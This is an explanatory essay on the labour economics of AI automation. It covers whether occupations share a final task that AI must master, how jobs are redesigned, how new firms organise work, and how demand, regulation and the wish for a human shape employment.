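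Suppose a job has three steps that each take a person 20 minutes, a check takes 10 minutes whether it covers one step or all three, and the AI repeats whatever fails a check. If the AI gets each step right with probability *p*, checking every step takes 30/*p* minutes on average, while checking only the end takes 10/*p*³. The single check becomes quicker when *p* passes about 58%. At that point, a tiny improvement suddenly changes how people work, by cutting the number of routine checks from three to one. Productivity hardly changes, because both arrangements take about 52 minutes per job there.

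A person still has to do the final check. An AI that could do this check in every field would make many jobs automatable at once, but checking usually requires knowledge of the field, so it may be a different task in each one. The same applies to dealing with clients, because calming a hotel guest and preparing a witness for trial require different knowledge, and mistakes have different consequences.

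### Do occupations share a last task?

Many occupations draw on the same skills. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) examined 287 American occupations that use computers, with 2,131 tasks from O\*NET. Five kinds of skill (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) covered 71.9% of the tasks. An AI that became reliable at all five would affect all of these occupations.

It might not complete many of them, however. Each occupation in this sample has about seven tasks. If the five skills had an independent 71.9% chance of covering each task, they would cover all seven in only about one occupation in ten. Real coverage is surely less random, so the true share could be quite different. The categories are also broad, since "writing" includes both a legal brief and a product description. The fact that occupations overlap in most tasks is therefore weak evidence that they overlap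 in the last one.

O\*NET doesn't record which task AI will master last, and it has other weaknesses. In a June 2026 conversation with Patel, Imas called it rarely updated and "super low quality". *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which used language models to rate occupational tasks, gives some examples of what might hold AI back. One is a neuropsychologist's counselling, which needs someone to be physically present. Another is a task whose main obstacle is combining data from a company's internal systems. The first might need a robot or a change in what patients accept, and the second needs access and documentation. No single advance in reliability would provide all of these. But the examples are a few selected explanations written by a model, so they show how last tasks could differ, but not how common each kind is.

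Better evidence comes from how people already use AI. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with Anthropic's data on what people use it for. O\*NET doesn't give the order of the steps in each kind of work, so they took it from practitioners' descriptions for business processes and had a language model work it out for occupations. They found that people were more likely to leave the same kind of step to AI in workflows where AI also did the steps before and after it. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI for fewer of them when those steps were scattered.

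This is a problem for the idea that one newly reliable skill opens many jobs at once. If AI learned to reconcile two lists perfectly, that might complete a long chain of steps AI can do in one occupation but add only an isolated step in another, where someone would still have to prepare the input and check the output. The results come from an early stage of adoption, and the clustering could also arise because some whole workflows suit AI better for reasons the ratings don't capture. Demirer and colleagues expect the clustering to grow as AI becomes reliable enough for longer chains.

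An earlier wave of automation also left different work behind in similar jobs. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks' wages then rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the expertise that the remaining work required, which had become more specialised for accounting clerks and easier for new people to learn for inventory clerks.

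On this evidence, occupations seem more likely to have different last tasks than to all share one, although smaller groups may well share theirs. Bookkeepers, payroll clerks and billing clerks probably have more in common with one another than with neuropsychologists. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a compatible result. In its model, firms automate tasks by gathering data, and data from one task can help with others. How fast automation spreads at first depends on how much the data help with other tasks, but the last tasks always take a long time. If those tasks are spread across many occupations, the jobs that contain them will become automatable slowly too.

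### Redesigned jobs and new firms

Employers can redesign a job before AI masters its last task. Suppose ten claims handlers each spend a tenth of their time with clients, and AI learns to do everything else. One person could then handle the clients for all ten, and the other nine jobs would disappear. With redesign, employment can fall steadily as AI takes over more of the work, and a later breakthrough in client contact would affect fewer jobs.

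How far this can go depends on how hard it is to separate a job's tasks. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu centre their explanation of how AI affects jobs on this difficulty. In a talk at Princeton, Garicano gave radiology as an example of a job whose tasks are hard to separate. Radiologists read images, but they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide difficult cases. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace them, but radiology is now among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at a record pace.

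When tasks are split between workers, the next worker has to reconstruct what the previous one knew. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* weighs this drawback against the cost of having an expert do simple work. In this model, automation tends to split a job when the machine connects to other work in standard ways, and to widen it when operating the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context. A hospital that uses AI to read images could therefore have its radiologists oversee the software in addition to consulting, or hire a specialist to oversee it so that the radiologists can concentrate on consultation.

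Tasks may also be linked because doing one keeps a worker good at another. *Workflows and Automation* shows that when AI becomes able to do the first few tasks in such a group, output may change little or not at all, since people keep doing them to stay skilled. Output changes more when AI can do the rest, because it then makes sense for people to stop doing the earlier tasks too. A lawyer who reads contracts partly to learn how the client's business works might go on reading them long after AI could do it reliably.

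These models imply that when a job's tasks are easy to separate, firms can cut human work gradually, long before AI masters every task. If the tasks are hard to separate, people keep the whole job for longer, and change is more likely to be sudden when it comes. The common-threshold view depends most on many of these hard-to-separate jobs sharing the same last task for AI to master.

Some jobs have so few important tasks that redesign hardly matters. Imas contrasts long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving safely from one place to another, with management consultants, who combine at least seven or eight tasks. He thinks the drivers are in more danger, although lists of occupations exposed to AI usually rank consultants higher. A single gain in reliability could make it possible to automate trucking but not consulting, even if AI already did most of what consultants do.

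New firms can also organise the work so that the difficult task never arises. Imas describes warehouses that were designed for machines from the start and run around the clock with very little human labour. Their builders didn't have to make a robot that could do everything a person does in an ordinary warehouse. Similarly, a new insurer could accept claims only through a structured form and so avoid the letters and scans that an older company's AI agent handles unreliably. This could open an industry to automation before AI becomes reliable at the difficult task. But new firms have to win customers from existing ones, so employment across the industry would probably change more slowly than the technology.

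### Demand, regulation and the wish for a person

Even after AI takes over most of a job, the number of people doing it depends on how much customers buy. Imas imagines a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If lower prices lead customers to buy more than ten times as many, the firm hires. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that when AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans argues that this happens only if there is enough demand for what they produce. Employment could therefore rise in some occupations and fall in others, even if they reached the same stage of automation together.

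Demand matters less once AI can do the last task too, because extra sales are then met by running more copies of the AI. But customers may want a person for that task however reliable the AI is. Imas told Patel that AI might do everything in a doctor's job except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient, and that patients might pay extra for a human to do that. If the same is true of teachers and financial advisers, their jobs share a last task, but greater reliability won't automate them. Imas says nobody has yet collected the data that would show which jobs are like this.

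Regulation can also create a last task by requiring a licensed professional to approve the result, even if AI does the approving better. Doctors, lawyers and accountants answer to different regulators, so these rules would probably end at different times. That would spread out changes that the technology alone might have caused all at once.

Even without such obstacles, a technology that can do an entire job may take a long time to replace the people in it. The American telephone company AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate its operators' work. As Imas pointed out to Patel, operators' jobs disappeared gradually between 1920 and 1940 even though the technology already existed, and many operators moved into worse-paid work.
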